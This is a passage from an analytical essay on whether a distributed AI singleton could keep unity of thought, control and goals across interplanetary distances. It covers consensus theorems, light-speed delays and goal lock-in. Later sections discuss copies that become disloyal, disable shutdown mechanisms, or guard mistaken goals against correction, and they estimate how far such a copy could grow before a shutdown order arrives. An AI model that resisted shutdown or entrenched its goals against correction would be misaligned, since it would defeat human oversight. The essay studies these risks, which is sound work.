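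Engineers get around the second theorem by relaxing its assumptions. Agreement is possible when delays have a known limit. When the limit is uncertain, a system can treat a member as failed if it doesn't respond within a set time, and let a majority continue. A well-designed procedure of this kind never reaches contradictory decisions, though it may stall while messages are being delayed or lost.

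They can't avoid the first theorem in the same way, but they can choose what to give up. In *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, Gilbert and Lynch describe systems that guarantee consistency and are available as often as possible, and others that do the reverse. A singleton could choose differently for each kind of decision. It might require confirmation from most of its sites before starting a war, but let each site repair its own cooling pumps immediately.

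### What the theorems imply for a singleton

Takahashi concedes that a system can often avoid these difficulties by waiting long enough. But he concludes that the theorems limit how fast a distributed system can guarantee a response, and therefore that an agent can't keep gaining an advantage forever by adding copies of itself.

Neither theorem sets such a speed limit. The CAP theorem is about whether a request gets an answer at all, and the theorem by Fischer and colleagues is about whether a group is guaranteed to reach a decision. The second also assumes that delays have no maximum, whereas the speed of light sets a minimum. If the link from New York to Tokyo always worked and never took more than 40 milliseconds, neither theorem would prevent the copies from agreeing, but they would still have to wait at least 36.2 milliseconds to hear from each other.

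*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) provides better support. It separates operations whose response time depends on network delay from those that take the same time whatever the delay. It shows that some levels of consistency are impossible unless response times grow in proportion to the delay. Since the speed of light sets a minimum delay over any distance, a decision that has to reflect the latest information from every site can't take less time than that minimum.

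Takahashi's conclusion therefore holds for such decisions, but not for everything a copy might do. A copy with standing orders to defend its own region can act at once if its response depends little on recent news from elsewhere. More copies would then let the singleton defend more regions, but wouldn't make any single response faster.

### Unity of thought, control and goals

If the copies have to act before they can consult each other, they may no longer be one agent. Adam Ford, a writer on the future of technology, has argued that a mind that spreads far enough must split into separate agents. Each copy sees and learns from different events, so the copies' knowledge and habits diverge. Cannell expected cultures of fast minds to drift apart for similar reasons.

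In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would allow an institution to store a complex set of values digitally, correct any errors and keep copies in many places. Such an institution could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt it.

Random errors would be a minor problem. If a site stores three copies of each bit and restores it by majority vote, the vote fails only when at least two copies have changed. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, that happens about three times in a trillion. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in 10^17. Each site can make these repairs alone, and two sites can confirm that their files match by exchanging a checksum of a few hundred bits.

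Ford's view and theirs are compatible, because a spreading mind can lose one kind of unity and keep another.

| Kind of unity | What distant parts have to share | How often | Effect of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | Intermediate results | At every global exchange | Larger systems think more slowly as a whole |
| Control | Reports and orders | Before a threat becomes too large to stop | Fails if the response arrives too late |
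| Goals | A standard for judging outcomes | Once, with occasional checks | No limit from delay alone |

A mind spread over several planets couldn't have a single fast train of thought, and its centre couldn't direct quick responses on every planet. Its parts could still work for the same ends. Bostrom allows a shared set of values to count as the agency behind a singleton, so such a group could qualify if its members could prevent threats wherever they arose.

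Having the same goals doesn't guarantee coordination. Two copies that lose contact may both decide to use the same reserve of fuel, or each may conclude that a rival has captured the other. A goal worded as "keep me in power" makes identical copies rivals, because "me" refers to a different copy in each case. Wording it as "keep the New York copy in power" gives every copy the same aim.

### Whether distant copies stay faithful

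Error correction preserves a file, but a copy also has to interpret the file and continue to obey it. This would be fairly easy if an AI stored its goals separately from everything else it learned, because it could then change its methods and beliefs while a protected record of its goals stayed the same. Today's language models have no such record. Their behaviour depends on all their weights together, and further training changes the weights. A designer could freeze a copy's weights, but then they couldn't store anything the copy learned from its surroundings. If the designer lets the weights change, a checksum can detect the change but can't show whether the copy's goals have changed too.

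Traders face a similar choice between reliability and adaptation. Wissner-Gross and Freer point out that machines at the two exchanges could imitate a computer placed between them by following an agreed strategy. Any information that reaches the middle would also reach each exchange no later than an order sent from the middle in response. But neither exchange could confirm in real time that the other half of the trade had happened, and a dishonest trader could exploit this to take risks without enough capital. Publishing the whole strategy in advance would allow checks, but the trader could no longer adapt to local events. Wissner-Gross and Freer propose that a trusted agency in the middle certify that both orders have gone out.

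A singleton could similarly post an overseer next to each distant copy. But the centre couldn't supervise the overseer promptly either, so it would have to trust it. An overseer that was itself a copy might share the faults it was supposed to detect. Without effective control, members can act against the interests of the whole. For example, Curtis and colleagues mention that one part of a loosely organised Dyson Mind might broadcast its location even if the rest wanted to stay hidden.

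How much damage a disloyal copy could do depends on how fast it can grow. Suppose it doubles its resources every T years and the centre is L light-years away. A report takes L years to arrive and a shutdown order takes as long to return, so the copy's resources have meanwhile grown by a factor of

2^(2L/T).

A copy on the Moon that doubles its resources every day would grow by only 0.002 percent in the 2.6 seconds a signal takes to reach the centre and return. A copy at the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, that doubles its resources every year would grow about 340-fold during the 8.4-year round trip. These figures hold only if the copy can't disable the shutdown mechanism. If the centre had to send a ship at a tenth of light speed, the copy would have 46 years, enough for more than 40 doublings if it didn't run out of matter and energy first. Over such distances the centre would have to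 make sure of a copy's loyalty before sending it out.

The stability that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe has an exception for intelligent action, which would include a copy deliberately revising its own goals. A copy that wants to achieve its present goals has a reason to protect them from change. But if its goals were slightly wrong from the start, or if it came to interpret them differently, it would have the same reason to protect the mistake, and error correction would help it do so.

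Human overseers would have much the same problem with a fast mind in the next room. A person who takes a minute to reply causes the same delay as someone who answers instantly from 9 million km away, more than twenty times the distance to the Moon. A mind running a million times faster than a human would wait almost two subjective years for either answer.
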